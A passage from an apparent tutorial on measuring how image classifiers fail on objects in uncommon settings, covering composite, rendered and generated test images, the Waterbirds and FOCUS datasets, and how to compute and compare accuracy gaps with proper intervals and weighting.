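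Zhang and colleagues propose two measures of whether such a dataset makes a good test. Covariate shift is how much the images differ between contexts, and it should be large. Concept shift is how much the labelling rule differs between contexts. In the simplest case, it is the share of images whose label would differ between the two contexts' rules. It should be small, since no classifier can label those images correctly under both rules.

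Concept shift is a particular risk with unusual settings, because the objects in the strangest pictures are often unusual too. In Madras and Zemel's car task, the hard positive on which group DRO improved most over standard training was a living room with a tiny toy car on a shelf. Whether that counts as a car depends on the annotator. A search for "ship on grass" could similarly return playground ships and model ships, and an error on one of these would be weak evidence of how grass affects the classifier.

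### Degrees of mismatch

All of these datasets sort pictures into two groups or into separate contexts, but real pictures do not always fit such clear categories. *ORIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, includes a manual check of 150 questions about objects present in unexpected surroundings. The checkers judged 82 to be strongly out of place and 65 to be borderline, and found labelling errors in the other three. The surroundings were also unusual in different ways, with the whole scene wrong for the object in 70 questions and the accompanying objects wrong for it in 61.

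The *Stranger Things* dataset (2026) separates unusual backgrounds from unusual companion objects. Its first tier shows an object alone against a natural or unusual background, and further tiers add one to four typical or atypical companions. A final group pairs objects that never occur together in the dataset's source data, such as a cow and a microwave.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) replaces the two groups, common and uncommon settings, with a continuous scale of mismatch between object and background, and reports that recognition declines steadily along it. If this holds for ordinary photographs, the size of an accuracy gap depends heavily on where a dataset's makers drew the line between common and uncommon, and gaps from two datasets cannot be compared unless we know how extreme their settings are. However, the study's images are composites, made by placing objects cut out of ImageNet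 photographs, in 918 classes, on backgrounds from which the original object has been erased. This method can show one object against backgrounds from the whole range of the scale, which no collection of found photographs could do.

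## Making test images in which only the background changes

Composite images are somewhat less realistic than ordinary photographs, but they allow more control. Two photographs of cows, one in a field and one on a beach, usually differ in distance, pose and light as well as setting, and any of these differences could explain why a network recognises only one of the cows. A pair of composites can show the same cow against two backgrounds. If the network labels it "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand, the change of background caused the error, provided that nothing else changed.

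Changing only the background is hard. A cow pasted onto a new background may have a rough edge or no shadow, and these faults can also affect the network's output. A good test set therefore needs control images with the same faults but a background that fits the object.

### Cutting and pasting in the Backgrounds Challenge

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made the Backgrounds Challenge from ImageNet photographs. They merged 370 of ImageNet's labels into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, to create ImageNet-9, which has 450 test images per class. They separated objects from backgrounds using the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in ImageNet, and GrabCut, an algorithm that traces the object's outline inside each box. They then made seven altered versions of each image.

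The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet50 networks, one trained on about 180,000 images of the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet. Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11%.

| Version | Object | Background | Trained on nine classes | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out | From an image of the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
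| Mixed-Rand | Cut out | From an image of a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out | From the next class in the list | 71.2% | – |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black | 84.1% | – |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% | – |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0% | – |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The gap is 14.3 percentage points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Both versions contain cut-out objects on backgrounds taken from other images, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of the cut-outs' rough edges.

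Without Mixed-Same, the two networks would look about equally dependent on backgrounds. Accuracy falls by 20.7 points for the first and 19.9 for the second between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand. But the ImageNet network already loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still matches the object's class, while the other network loses only 6.4. Most of the ImageNet network's loss therefore comes from the cutting and pasting, or from losing the object's original background. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on ImageNet reduces the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Finer labels reduced it by 2.3 points, and more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

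The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because a randomly chosen background class matches the object's class about one time in nine. Removing those cases raises the first network's gap from 14.3 to about 16 points. With Mixed-Next, where the background is always wrong, the difference is 18.7 points.

The study's best-known result is for adversarially chosen backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the collection made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case found by trying many backgrounds on each object, so it does not measure how often a classifier will fail. A few backgrounds cause most of the errors. The most effective insect background made the classifier predict "insect" for 52% of objects that were not insects, and all the insect backgrounds together did so for about 67%.

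Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set needs the background to classify 35% of the test images, meaning that it gets the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong. The true share is probably well under 35%, because this comparison does not control for the effect of pasting. The same network's accuracy is 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the total loss already appears on Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the correct class.

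### What the hole gives away

Images with the object removed are meant to test how much the background alone reveals, but the gap left by the object can also give clues to its class. The network trained on nine classes scores 55.8% when a black silhouette replaces the object and 34.0% when a black box does. A bird's silhouette still looks like a bird, which accounts for much of the 22-point difference, although the box also hides more of the background.

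A box covering the object still reveals its size and proportions. To measure this effect, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black on background-only images. It got about 23% right, twice the rate of guessing. Covering the object with strips of the surrounding background hides the box better. The network trained on nine classes also scores higher on those images than on images with a black box (43.6% against 34.0%), probably because a large black rectangle is unfamiliar.

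An inpainting model, a network that generates plausible content for a missing region, could also fill the hole. Xiao and colleagues decided against using one because it may have learned that insects sit on flowers and paint one in. *How Far Is Too Far?*, the 2026 study that places objects on backgrounds at graded distances, does use inpainting, but a person chose the region to remove and repeated the process when necessary. Automatic inpainting had often left repeated textures, impossible structures or parts of the original object. The study kept 1,137 backgrounds that passed inspection.

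### Waterbirds

The Backgrounds Challenge tests networks already trained on ordinary photographs. The Waterbirds dataset also controls the training images, so its makers know exactly how strongly bird type correlates with background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, which has a pixel-level outline of every bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then pasted the birds onto scene photographs from Places, which showed either oceans and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forests.

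In the training set, 95% of the images of each kind of bird have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, the images of each kind are split evenly between land and water backgrounds, which leaves enough mismatched images to measure accuracy on them. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
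| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues gave a pretrained ResNet50 standard training on these images, and it classified every training image correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest among the four groups, was 60.0%. The average is high despite this failure because they weighted the groups by their share of the training images, where mismatched birds make up only 5%.

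They did not publish this network's accuracy for each group, but the group sizes limit what those accuracies could be. Waterbirds on water count for 22% of the average, so an accuracy of 60% for that group would have lowered the average to 91% or less. The same accuracy for landbirds on land would have lowered it much further. The worst group must therefore be one of the mismatched ones. By the same arithmetic, accuracy was at least about 97% for landbirds on land and at least about 90% for waterbirds on water.

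Waterbirds on land are probably the harder of the two mismatched groups. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 among the training images with a land background, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 among those with a water background. The ratios differ because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, which can bias a network toward predicting "landbird" whatever the background. Some of the errors on waterbirds in forests may therefore have little to do with the forest. Comparing the error rate on these images with the rate for waterbirds on water, rather than with the overall average, controls for this class imbalance.

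The results for standard training also depend heavily on how long the network trains and how strongly large weights are penalised. After one pass through the images, Sagawa and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. After 300 passes, the figures were 100% and 60.0%. With a strong penalty on large weights, the test figure was 21.3%. The improvement with longer training fits the theories in which a network learns the spurious feature first and deals with the exceptions later. The network did not merely memorise the exceptions, since that would not have raised accuracy so far on new birds. Anyone quoting a Waterbirds baseline should report both the training length and the penalty.

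Waterbirds is still widely used. For example, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a standard test of spurious correlation. The dataset covers one pair of labels and four types of scene, so it is better suited to comparisons under a known correlation than to estimates of how classifiers fail on photographs in general.

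The images are all composites, so every group contains pasted edges. An imperfect outline could still give the network information about the label. If the cut-out of a duck keeps a thin rim of lake from the original photo, that rim appears in every new scene. The network could then recognise some waterbirds by the rim, and the pasted background would seem to matter less than it does. One can test for this by trimming a few pixels from every outline and measuring the accuracy again.

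### Testing for faults in pasted images

Pasting usually gets size and position wrong as well. *How Far Is Too Far?* first scales each object's longer dimension to 50 to 60% of the corresponding side of the background, so a hen can be as large as an airliner. It places objects at random, so they can hang in mid-air. It also limits width and height separately, which squashes or stretches many of the objects, changing their proportions by roughly 15% on average.

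These faults lower accuracy, but they can distort a comparison between backgrounds only if they are worse for one background than for the other. The study therefore tests whether they get worse as the mismatch between object and background grows. It measures mismatch by the distance between two labels' weights in the output layer of a trained network, averaged over ten networks. For each background, the study ranks all the labels by their distance from the original object's label. Averaged over 35 models, accuracy was 14.5 points lower for objects from the 25 most distant labels than for those from the 25 nearest.

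None of 18 measured properties, including size, position and the complexity of the outline, varied much with distance. The largest correlation was 0.027, and no single property accounted for more than 0.4 points of the decline. The difficulty of individual cut-outs mattered more. Adjusting for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out shrank the decline by about a third, to 9.9 points. The objects far from a given background often seem to have been ones that the models tended to misclassify on any background.

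The study measured the jump in brightness and colour along each object's edge in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Adjusting for these measurements changed the median slope only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks. This is good evidence that rough edges from pasting did not cause the decline, though they may still lower accuracy at every distance. The adjustments can't fully separate the effect of an odd combination of object and scene from the effect of a composite that looks wrong for other reasons, such as light falling from different sides.

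Smaller test sets can use a simpler check: pasting the object back onto its own background. This has to include removing the object, filling the hole, and pasting the cut-out with the same changes of size and position as in the other test images, because putting the object straight back into its hole would only restore the photograph. Any drop in accuracy from the original photograph then comes from the procedure. A same-class background, as in Mixed-Same, serves the same purpose and doesn't require a convincing repair of the hole behind the object.

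As another check, *How Far Is Too Far?* shows objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. Accuracy on all three is 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The similarity of these drops suggests that the models are reacting to the loss of the usual background rather than to a particular replacement.

### Rendering from 3D models

Rendering starts from a digital model of the object's shape and surface. A program places this model in a digital scene and computes what a camera would record. Nobody has to cut the object out of a photograph, and the program can calculate the shadows and set the object's size correctly. It can also change the background, camera angle or lighting separately, which a collection of photographs does not allow. 3DB, a software framework published in 2021, automates the procedure. The user supplies the models and scenes and specifies what may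 vary, and the framework renders the images and tests a classifier on them.

A cow standing on snow is lit partly by light reflected from the snow. If the renderer reproduces this, the cow's pixels change along with the background, and a change in the classifier's answer may be due to the lighting. If the renderer keeps the light on the cow fixed, the cow looks pasted in. It is best to render both versions. If the answer changes in both, lighting is an unlikely explanation.

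The 3D models can also cause errors. A cow with plastic-looking skin may be hard to recognise anywhere, and a set with five cow models tests only five cows, however many images are rendered. Each model should therefore be tested in an ordinary setting first. If the classifier fails to recognise it there, further failures in unusual settings reveal little about the effect of the setting. Objects that float above the ground or have feet sunk into it show that the program has miscalculated where they touch the scene. For small objects, researchers can photograph a real one in a similar pose and place and check whether the classifier gives the same answer as for the rendering.

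Rendered scenes come with a record of which pixels belong to which object, so they can also be used to measure how accurate automatic cut-outs are. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on synthetic scenes with objects drawn from a set of about 1,000 realistic 3D scans. They compared each true outline with the best-matching predicted one, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Segment Anything, a widely used segmentation model, averaged 73.5 in scenes with 3 to 10 objects and 69.7 in scenes with 11 to 23. A single clear object is presumably easier, but these scores are low enough to justify checking automatic cut-outs by eye before using them in a test.

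### Generating images with diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. It can generate a picture of a deer in a bedroom in seconds, usually with plausible shadows and no pasted edges. Spawrious, a test set of dogs against different natural backgrounds, was made with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) adapted the Spawrious generator to make Pawrious, whose two labels are companion dogs and working dogs. In the training images, 90% of the companion dogs are on snow and 90% of the working dogs are in jungle. The validation and test images include all four combinations of label and background, as in Waterbirds.

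In these sets the description controls the background, but each image shows a newly generated dog. A comparison between backgrounds is therefore valid only on average, and only if the generator draws equally recognisable dogs in both. It may not, because it learned from web images in which objects and backgrounds are correlated. Given a prompt for a dog in snow, it may draw thicker fur, or a smaller dog further away. The object then changes along with the background, which a controlled image is meant to prevent.

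One can keep the object fixed by masking it in a photograph and having a generative model fill in only the surroundings. The model may still extend the object past the edge of the mask, giving a dog a longer tail or extra legs. Outlining the object again in the finished image and comparing that outline with the original mask reveals such additions. *How Far Is Too Far?* notes that recent generative and inpainting methods make backgrounds more varied but do not precisely control how far each background is from the object.

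The generator may also leave the object out, or draw something that nobody would call a dog. The label comes from the description, so the test then counts a reasonable answer as an error. People can discard the faulty images, preferably without seeing the intended label. Using another model to check whether each image matches its description takes less human work. But if that model also relies on backgrounds, it will discard good pictures of dogs in odd places, and the remaining images will make the classifier under test look more robust than it is.

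Selecting images for their difficulty has the opposite effect. ImageNet-D, a set of generated images that includes a subset with varied backgrounds, keeps images that several existing classifiers got wrong, and people then check them. The human check is essential. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 generated images are faulty, and that a classifier gets all of those wrong along with 10% of the other 950. Keeping only the images it gets wrong leaves 95 good images and 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty images rises from 5% to 34%. Even without the faulty images, the set is hard by design, like ImageNet-A.

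Removing the background helps show how much of the difficulty it causes. Rubinstein and colleagues hid everything outside the object's predicted outline before classification. On Waterbirds and Mixed-Rand, accuracy came close to 100%, which suggests that the backgrounds had caused nearly all the errors there. On the background subset of ImageNet-D, the best accuracy they report is 78.5%, so more than a fifth of the images were still misclassified, perhaps because the generated objects are unusual or because the outlines were poor. With outlines from a weaker method, the best result was 71.5%. These scores also depend on selecting the right object, and one of the study's two selection rules uses the true label, so they show what masking could achieve rather than what a working system would.

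### When to use controlled images

Controlled images are better for testing whether a background changes a network's prediction, especially when suitable photographs are rare, as with a deer in a bedroom. For ordinary animals and vehicles with good outlines, pasting with a same-class control takes little work and keeps the pixels of a real object. Rendering is worth the extra work when viewpoint or light has to vary separately from the background. Generated scenes look more natural than pasted ones, but someone has to check that the objects haven't changed.

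Estimating how often a classifier will fail in use requires photographs from the places where it will be used. Results on the Backgrounds Challenge alone range from a 6-point gap to an 87.5% failure rate, depending on the network and on how the experimenter picks the background, and none of these figures predicts the failure rate on a farm or a road. Photographs and edited images work well in sequence. If photographs show that a classifier does badly on cows on beaches, the experimenter can then paste the same cows onto pasture, and onto other beaches as a control, to measure how much of the loss is due to the beach.

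## Measuring the drop in accuracy, with a worked example

The accuracy gap is the difference between two accuracies, and its size depends on three earlier decisions: which of the network's labels count as correct, which images count as uncommon, and how much weight each class gets. For example, in the published results for ResNet50 on FOCUS, the gap can be 8 points or 24, depending on the comparison.

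### From 1,000 labels to ten classes

A network trained on ImageNet picks one of 1,000 labels, but FOCUS has ten classes, so the tester needs a mapping from ImageNet labels to FOCUS classes. "Container ship" and "fireboat" count as ships, for example, and more than a hundred breeds count as dogs. The network's output is a position in a list, so the mapping has to use the same order as the network. Matching by number also avoids mistakes with names, since some labels include several synonyms. Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, a widely used online copy of the dataset, numbers the labels from zero and gives one of them as "great white shark, white shark, man-eater, man-eating shark".

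There are two common ways to apply the mapping. One takes the network's most probable label and checks which class it belongs to. The other adds up the probabilities of all the labels in each class and picks the class with the highest total. Suppose that, for a photo of a ship on a lawn, a network gives "lawn mower" a probability of 0.25, "container ship" 0.20, "ocean liner" 0.15 and "fireboat" 0.10. The first method gives lawn mower, which is wrong. The second gives ship, which is right, because the ship labels total 0.45. Both methods are valid, but accuracies measured with one aren't comparable to accuracies measured with the other.

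Adding probabilities favours classes with many labels. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 labels would give dogs more than 10% and planes, which have two main labels, only about 0.2%. Random guessing among the labels would also be right much more often for dogs than for planes.

The choice of mapping can change the measured accuracy a great deal. *Benchmarking Zero Shot Recognition* (2024) tested a version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with label names. The model got 50.15% of the images right when it was given the names of broad classes, and 86.35% when it was given the names of narrow classes and each answer was then converted to the broad class it belongs to. This 36-point difference, with the same model and task, is larger than any accuracy gap that Kattakinda and Feizi report for FOCUS. Part of the gain may come from names that fit the pictures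 better. Converting the answers also means that confusing two members of the same broad class, such as two breeds of dog, doesn't count as an error.

Some classes have no good counterpart in ImageNet. It has no label for deer, and the closest labels are antelopes such as the impala and the gazelle. Its only label for ordinary horses is "sorrel", which means a chestnut-coloured horse. If a network labels a deer "impala", the tester can count this as correct, count it as wrong, or leave deer out and report on nine classes. Counting it as correct seems fair, since "impala" is the closest label available, but the tester should also report the result without deer.

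Kattakinda and Feizi found that CLIP scored zero on horses. The class name "sorrel", which is also the name of a plant, may be to blame, although nobody has tested this for FOCUS. *Learning To Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) describes how ambiguous or technical names, such as "bow" and "bat", lower the accuracy of such models. A class that a model never gets right has a gap of zero, because accuracy cannot fall any further in uncommon settings. Including that class makes the model look more robust. If horses made up a tenth of the images on each side of a comparison, a zero on horses would reduce a gap of 24 points on the other nine classes to 21.6 points overall.

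A poor mapping can also create a gap where there is none. If the mapping leaves ImageNet's "snowplow" label out of the truck class, then labeling a truck in falling snow "snowplow" counts as an error, and this error is unlikely in sunshine. Suppose, hypothetically, that this happened in 40 of the 597 FOCUS photographs in which only the weather is uncommon. Counting those answers as correct would raise accuracy on the 597 photographs by 6.7 percentage points.

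ImageNet also has labels for places, such as "seashore" and "lakeside". A network that calls a ship on a beach "seashore" has named something in the picture, which is a different failure from calling the ship a truck. It helps to count three kinds of error separately: another of the ten classes, the name of a place, and everything else. The tester should finalize the mapping before looking at results by setting, because it is easy to justify accepting or rejecting a borderline label afterwards.

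### Dividing the images and computing the gap

The time of day, weather and location in a FOCUS image can each be common or uncommon for the object, which gives eight combinations. The tester sorts the images by combination and, for each group, divides the number of correct answers by the number of images to get the accuracy.

The overall gap is the accuracy on images with no uncommon aspect minus the accuracy on all the others. For a single aspect, such as weather, there are two different comparisons. Kattakinda and Feizi's gap for an aspect *a* ignores the other two aspects:

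gap(a) = accuracy where *a* is common − accuracy where *a* is uncommon.

The gap for time therefore compares all day images with all night images, except for frogs, for which night counts as common. The second comparison isolates the aspect by subtracting accuracy on images where only *a* is uncommon from accuracy on images where no aspect is uncommon.

The tester also has to decide whether to count images with an aspect marked "none" as common or leave them out. An image with several locations can end up on both sides of the first comparison. For example, a plane beside a lake may have both grass and water in view, one common for planes and the other not.

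### ResNet50 on the 2021 version

Kattakinda and Feizi tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on the 2021 version of FOCUS was 69.2% on images with nothing uncommon and lower in every other group. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated from the accuracies and group sizes.

| Uncommon aspects | Images | Accuracy | 95% interval | Drop from 69.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 752 | 58.6% | ±3.5 points | 10.6 points |
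| Weather only | 597 | 48.3% | ±4.0 points | 20.9 points |
| Location only | 5,181 | 44.8% | ±1.4 points | 24.4 points |
| Any two | 647 | about 37% | ±3.7 points | about 33 points |
| All of the above | 7,177 | about 45.8% | ±1.2 points | about 23.4 points |

Of the 647 images with two uncommon aspects, 51 have uncommon time and weather, 440 have uncommon time and location, and 156 have uncommon weather and location. Images with all three are too few to affect the total.

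The overall accuracy is found by multiplying each group's accuracy by its number of images, adding the results, and dividing by the total number of images. The network correctly classified about 441 images with only an uncommon time, 288 with only uncommon weather, 2,321 with only an uncommon location, and 237 with two uncommon aspects. That is 3,287 correct answers out of 7,177, or 45.8%, so the gap is 69.2 − 45.8 = 23.4 percentage points.

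The first three accuracies should be weighted by their number of images when averaged. A plain average gives 50.6%, and a gap of 18.6 points, because it counts the 597 images with uncommon weather as heavily as the 5,181 with an uncommon location. Images where only the location is uncommon make up 72% of the total, so the weighted overall gap mostly reflects uncommon locations.

This weighting reflects the images Kattakinda and Feizi searched for and found, and anyone using the classifier will encounter a different mix of images. Suppose a camera records familiar objects in familiar places, and its uncommon images are 80% ordinary night scenes and 20% bad weather by day. With the accuracies in the table, the network would classify 0.8 × 58.6 + 0.2 × 48.3 = 56.5% of them correctly, so the gap would be 12.7 points. Publishing the accuracy for each part is therefore more useful than publishing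 the overall gap, because other people can apply their own weights.

Kattakinda and Feizi report smaller gaps than the drops in the table: 8 points for time, 16 for weather and 19 for location. These figures come from the first comparison, which ignores the other two aspects. More than 5,000 of the images with common weather have an uncommon location, and they lower the accuracy on the "common" side. The gaps for time and weather match the published accuracies only if one leaves out the images marked "none". Including them would give gaps of about 9 and 20 points. The location gap is probably smaller because many photographs show a common location next to an uncommon one and so count on both sides.

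The 20.9-point figure is the better estimate of how much bad weather reduces recognition accuracy, because it comes from images taken in common places and in daylight. The 16-point figure is the difference in accuracy between good and bad weather in this collection.

### How precise the figures are

Another set of photographs gathered in the same way would give slightly different accuracies. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the usual 95% interval is

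p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For images where only the location is uncommon, *p* is 0.448 and *n* is 5,181. The square root is 0.0069, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0135, or about 1.4 points. For the 51 images with uncommon time and weather, an accuracy of about 37% would have an interval of 13 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 25% or as high as 50%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. A tester who wants an interval of 5 points either way needs about 385 images in the group if accuracy is near 50%.

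A gap has uncertainty from both sides. Its interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where the subscripts stand for the common and uncommon images. FOCUS has more than 10,000 common images, which contribute very little, so the interval for the overall gap is about 1.5 points either way. The same formula can compare two of the uncommon parts. Weather lowered accuracy by 10.3 points more than time did, with an interval of about 5.3 points, so that difference is unlikely to be chance. Location lowered it by 3.5 points more than weather, with an interval of about 4.2, so the images don't establish which of the two is worse.

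The simple formula fails when a network gets none or all of a small group right. With 0 correct out of 12, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true accuracy were known to be exactly 0%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, puts the upper limit at 24%.

Both formulas treat the images as independent, but photographs from the web often come in batches. Someone may post five pictures of a deer on a street, all taken in the same minute, and a network that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. If the images came in batches of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same batch, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The interval for location would then widen from 1.4 to 2.0 points. If the photographers are known, the tester can resample whole batches many times and see how much the gap varies, instead of assuming a correlation.

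None of this covers mistakes in the setting labels, which don't average out as the dataset grows. When an image with a common setting lands in the uncommon group, or the other way round, the two groups become more alike. If the mislabelled images are otherwise typical, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrongly placed images in the two groups. If 10% of the images in the uncommon group belonged in the common group, and there were no mistakes the other way, a true gap of 26 points would appear as 23.4. Checking a few hundred labels by hand gives a rough estimate of these shares, and is probably a better use of time than collecting a few thousand more images of common locations.

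### When two aspects are uncommon at once

If the drops add up, accuracy on cars photographed at night in an uncommon location would fall by 10.6 points for the night and 24.4 for the location, to 34.2%. The same calculation gives 37.7% for uncommon time and weather, and 23.9% for uncommon weather and location. Averaging these three predictions, weighted by the number of images in each pair, gives 32.0% for all 647 images.

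The network got about 37% of them right, about 5 points better than the prediction. The uncertainty in this difference is also about 5 points, including uncertainty from both the 647 images and the single-aspect accuracies used in the prediction. This is weak evidence that the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the single-aspect drops.

Alternatively, each uncommon aspect may remove a fixed share of the correct answers. This would happen if darkness and an odd location caused errors independently, since darkness can't add an error on an image that the network already misclassifies because of its location. Of the answers that are correct in a common setting, 85% remain correct at an uncommon time (58.6/69.2), 70% in uncommon weather and 65% in an uncommon location. Multiplying the 69.2% accuracy in common settings by the relevant shares gives 37.9% for time and location, 40.9% for time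 and weather, and 31.3% for weather and location. The weighted prediction is 36.6%, which matches the pooled result almost exactly.

The good fit is only weak evidence. Two-thirds of the 647 images combine an uncommon time with an uncommon location, so the pooled result mostly reflects that pair, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Images with all three aspects uncommon would distinguish the two rules better, because adding the drops predicts an accuracy of 13% and multiplying the shares predicts 26%. But even the 2022 version has only 21 such images. With so few, a measured accuracy of 20% would have an interval of 17 points either way, which includes both predictions.

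### Why night can look easier than day

Mixing the aspects can reverse a gap as well as shrink it, as Kattakinda and Feizi recognise when discussing results in which night appears easier than day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network gets 70% right in common settings, and that night lowers accuracy by 10 points and an uncommon location by 25. People who search for uncommon locations mostly find daytime pictures, so 60% of the day images have an uncommon location, compared with 10% of the night images.

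Accuracy on the day images is then 70 − 0.6 × 25 = 55%, and on the night images it is 70 − 10 − 0.1 × 25 = 57.5%. Accuracy is 2.5 points higher on the night images, even though night lowers accuracy by 10 points in any given location. Time of day is confounded with location here, meaning that the two vary together, so we cannot attribute the difference to either one from this comparison.

The remedy is to compare like with like. Within common weather and common locations, ResNet50's accuracy was 10.6 points lower at night than by day. The tester can make the same comparison within uncommon locations, and average the two differences with fixed weights, such as the share of all images in each kind of location. This works as long as each cell has enough images. When some cells are too small, a regression can pool them:

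log-odds of a correct answer = b(class) + b₁ × time + b₂ × weather + b₃ × location,

where time, weather and location are each 1 if uncommon and 0 if common, and b(class) is a separate baseline for each kind of object. The coefficient b₁ then estimates the effect of an uncommon time with the class and the other two aspects held constant. The price is an assumption that the effects add up on the log-odds scale, which the last calculation gives some reason to doubt. For the 647 images with two uncommon aspects, adding the drops in log-odds also predicts about 32%.

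### Classes in unequal numbers

The mix of objects can distort an accuracy gap in the same way as the mix of settings. In this invented example, a network recognises dogs better than planes, and its accuracy on both drops by 10 points in uncommon settings.

| | Common settings | Uncommon settings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dogs | 90% (800 images) | 80% (200 images) |
| Accuracy on planes | 60% (200 images) | 50% (800 images) |
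| Accuracy on all images | 84% | 56% |

The pooled gap is 28 points, nearly three times the loss for either class, because most of the images in common settings show the easy object and most of those in uncommon settings show the hard one. If the numbers of dog and plane images were swapped, pooled accuracy would be 66% in common settings and 74% in uncommon settings, so the network would appear to do better in the uncommon ones.

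A class-balanced gap avoids this by computing the gap within each class first and then averaging over the *K* classes:

balanced gap = (1/K) × Σ [accuracy on class *c*, common − accuracy on class *c*, uncommon].

In the example, the balanced gap is 10 points with either mix. For FOCUS, it would give each of the ten classes equal weight, whether a class has 200 uncommon photographs or 1,000. The balanced gap ought to appear next to the pooled one because the classes in FOCUS differ in size and their uncommon settings were not equally easy to find.

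Balancing makes the result depend more on the smallest classes. If one of ten classes has only 10 uncommon images and the network gets half of them right, that class's accuracy has an interval of plus or minus 31 points, which alone adds about 3 points of uncertainty to the average. Balancing also doesn't ensure that every class has the same mix of settings. Most uncommon images of planes might show them on water, while most uncommon images of cats might show them in snow, so the tester still has to separate the aspects.

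### Worst-group accuracy

An average over classes can hide a complete failure in one of them. Worst-group accuracy, already used for Waterbirds, would reveal it:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all classes *c* and settings *s* of accuracy(*c*, *s*).

Worst-group accuracy also guards against a weakness of the gap, which can shrink because a network got worse. A network with 90% accuracy in common settings and 70% in uncommon ones has a gap of 20 points. Another with 60% and 55% has a gap of only 5 points, although it is worse in both settings. Its worst-group accuracy is also lower, so it would not look like an improvement by that measure.

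Waterbirds has four groups, the smallest with 642 test images. FOCUS has ten classes and eight combinations of aspects, which would divide it into 80 groups, many of them tiny or empty. The 51 images from 2021 with uncommon time and weather average about five per class. With groups this small, the lowest accuracy depends mostly on chance. Even with 20 groups of 50 images each, and a true accuracy of 50% in all of them, the worst group would score about 37% on average. A network tested on more groups would therefore tend to have a lower worst-group accuracy, even if its true accuracy were the same in every group.

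One solution is to merge groups until each has a few hundred images, for example by using only "common" and "uncommon" for each class. Another is to split the images in half at random, find the worst group in one half, and report that group's accuracy in the other half, which isn't affected by the luck involved in picking the minimum. Either way, the tester needs to fix the groups in advance and list them with their sizes. The figures in the ResNet50 table pool all ten classes, so the lowest, about 37%, is not a worst-group accuracy in this sense. The accuracy for some kinds of object in those settings must be at or below that average, and may be far below it.

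### The 2022 version

Kattakinda and Feizi changed the images for the 2022 version of FOCUS and tested several models on it. The overall accuracy gap ranged from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 for ResNet50. Depending on the model, the gap was 0 to 12 points for time, 17 to 23 for weather and 15 to 20 for location.

ResNet50's gap was 23.4 points on the 2021 images. The increase to 29.8 is not evidence that networks got worse, because the images differ between the two versions. Researchers should therefore always state which version of FOCUS they used, and should compare models on the same version.

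The difference of 8.2 points between CLIP and ResNet50 is too large to be sampling noise. With 6,669 uncommon images and 14,144 common ones, each overall gap has a margin of error of at most about 1.5 points. The difference between the two gaps has a margin of about 2 points if the models' errors are treated as unrelated. Both models were tested on the same images and probably misclassified many of the same ones, which would make the comparison more precise. Factors other than sampling noise could still affect the difference. CLIP's poor performance on horses could have made its gap look smaller, and a fair ranking also has to allow for each model's accuracy on ordinary images.

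For ResNet50, the overall gap is much larger than the gap for any single aspect, which reaches at most 23 points for any model. The single-aspect gaps are not parts of a total, but most of the uncommon images have an uncommon location, so the overall gap should still be close to the location gap. The mismatch probably has the same cause as in 2021. The overall comparison uses a clean group of common images, while the location comparison probably counts many images on both sides. Similarly, the gap of zero for time could arise because the day images have more difficult locations, as in the invented example, so it does not show that darkness left some model unaffected.

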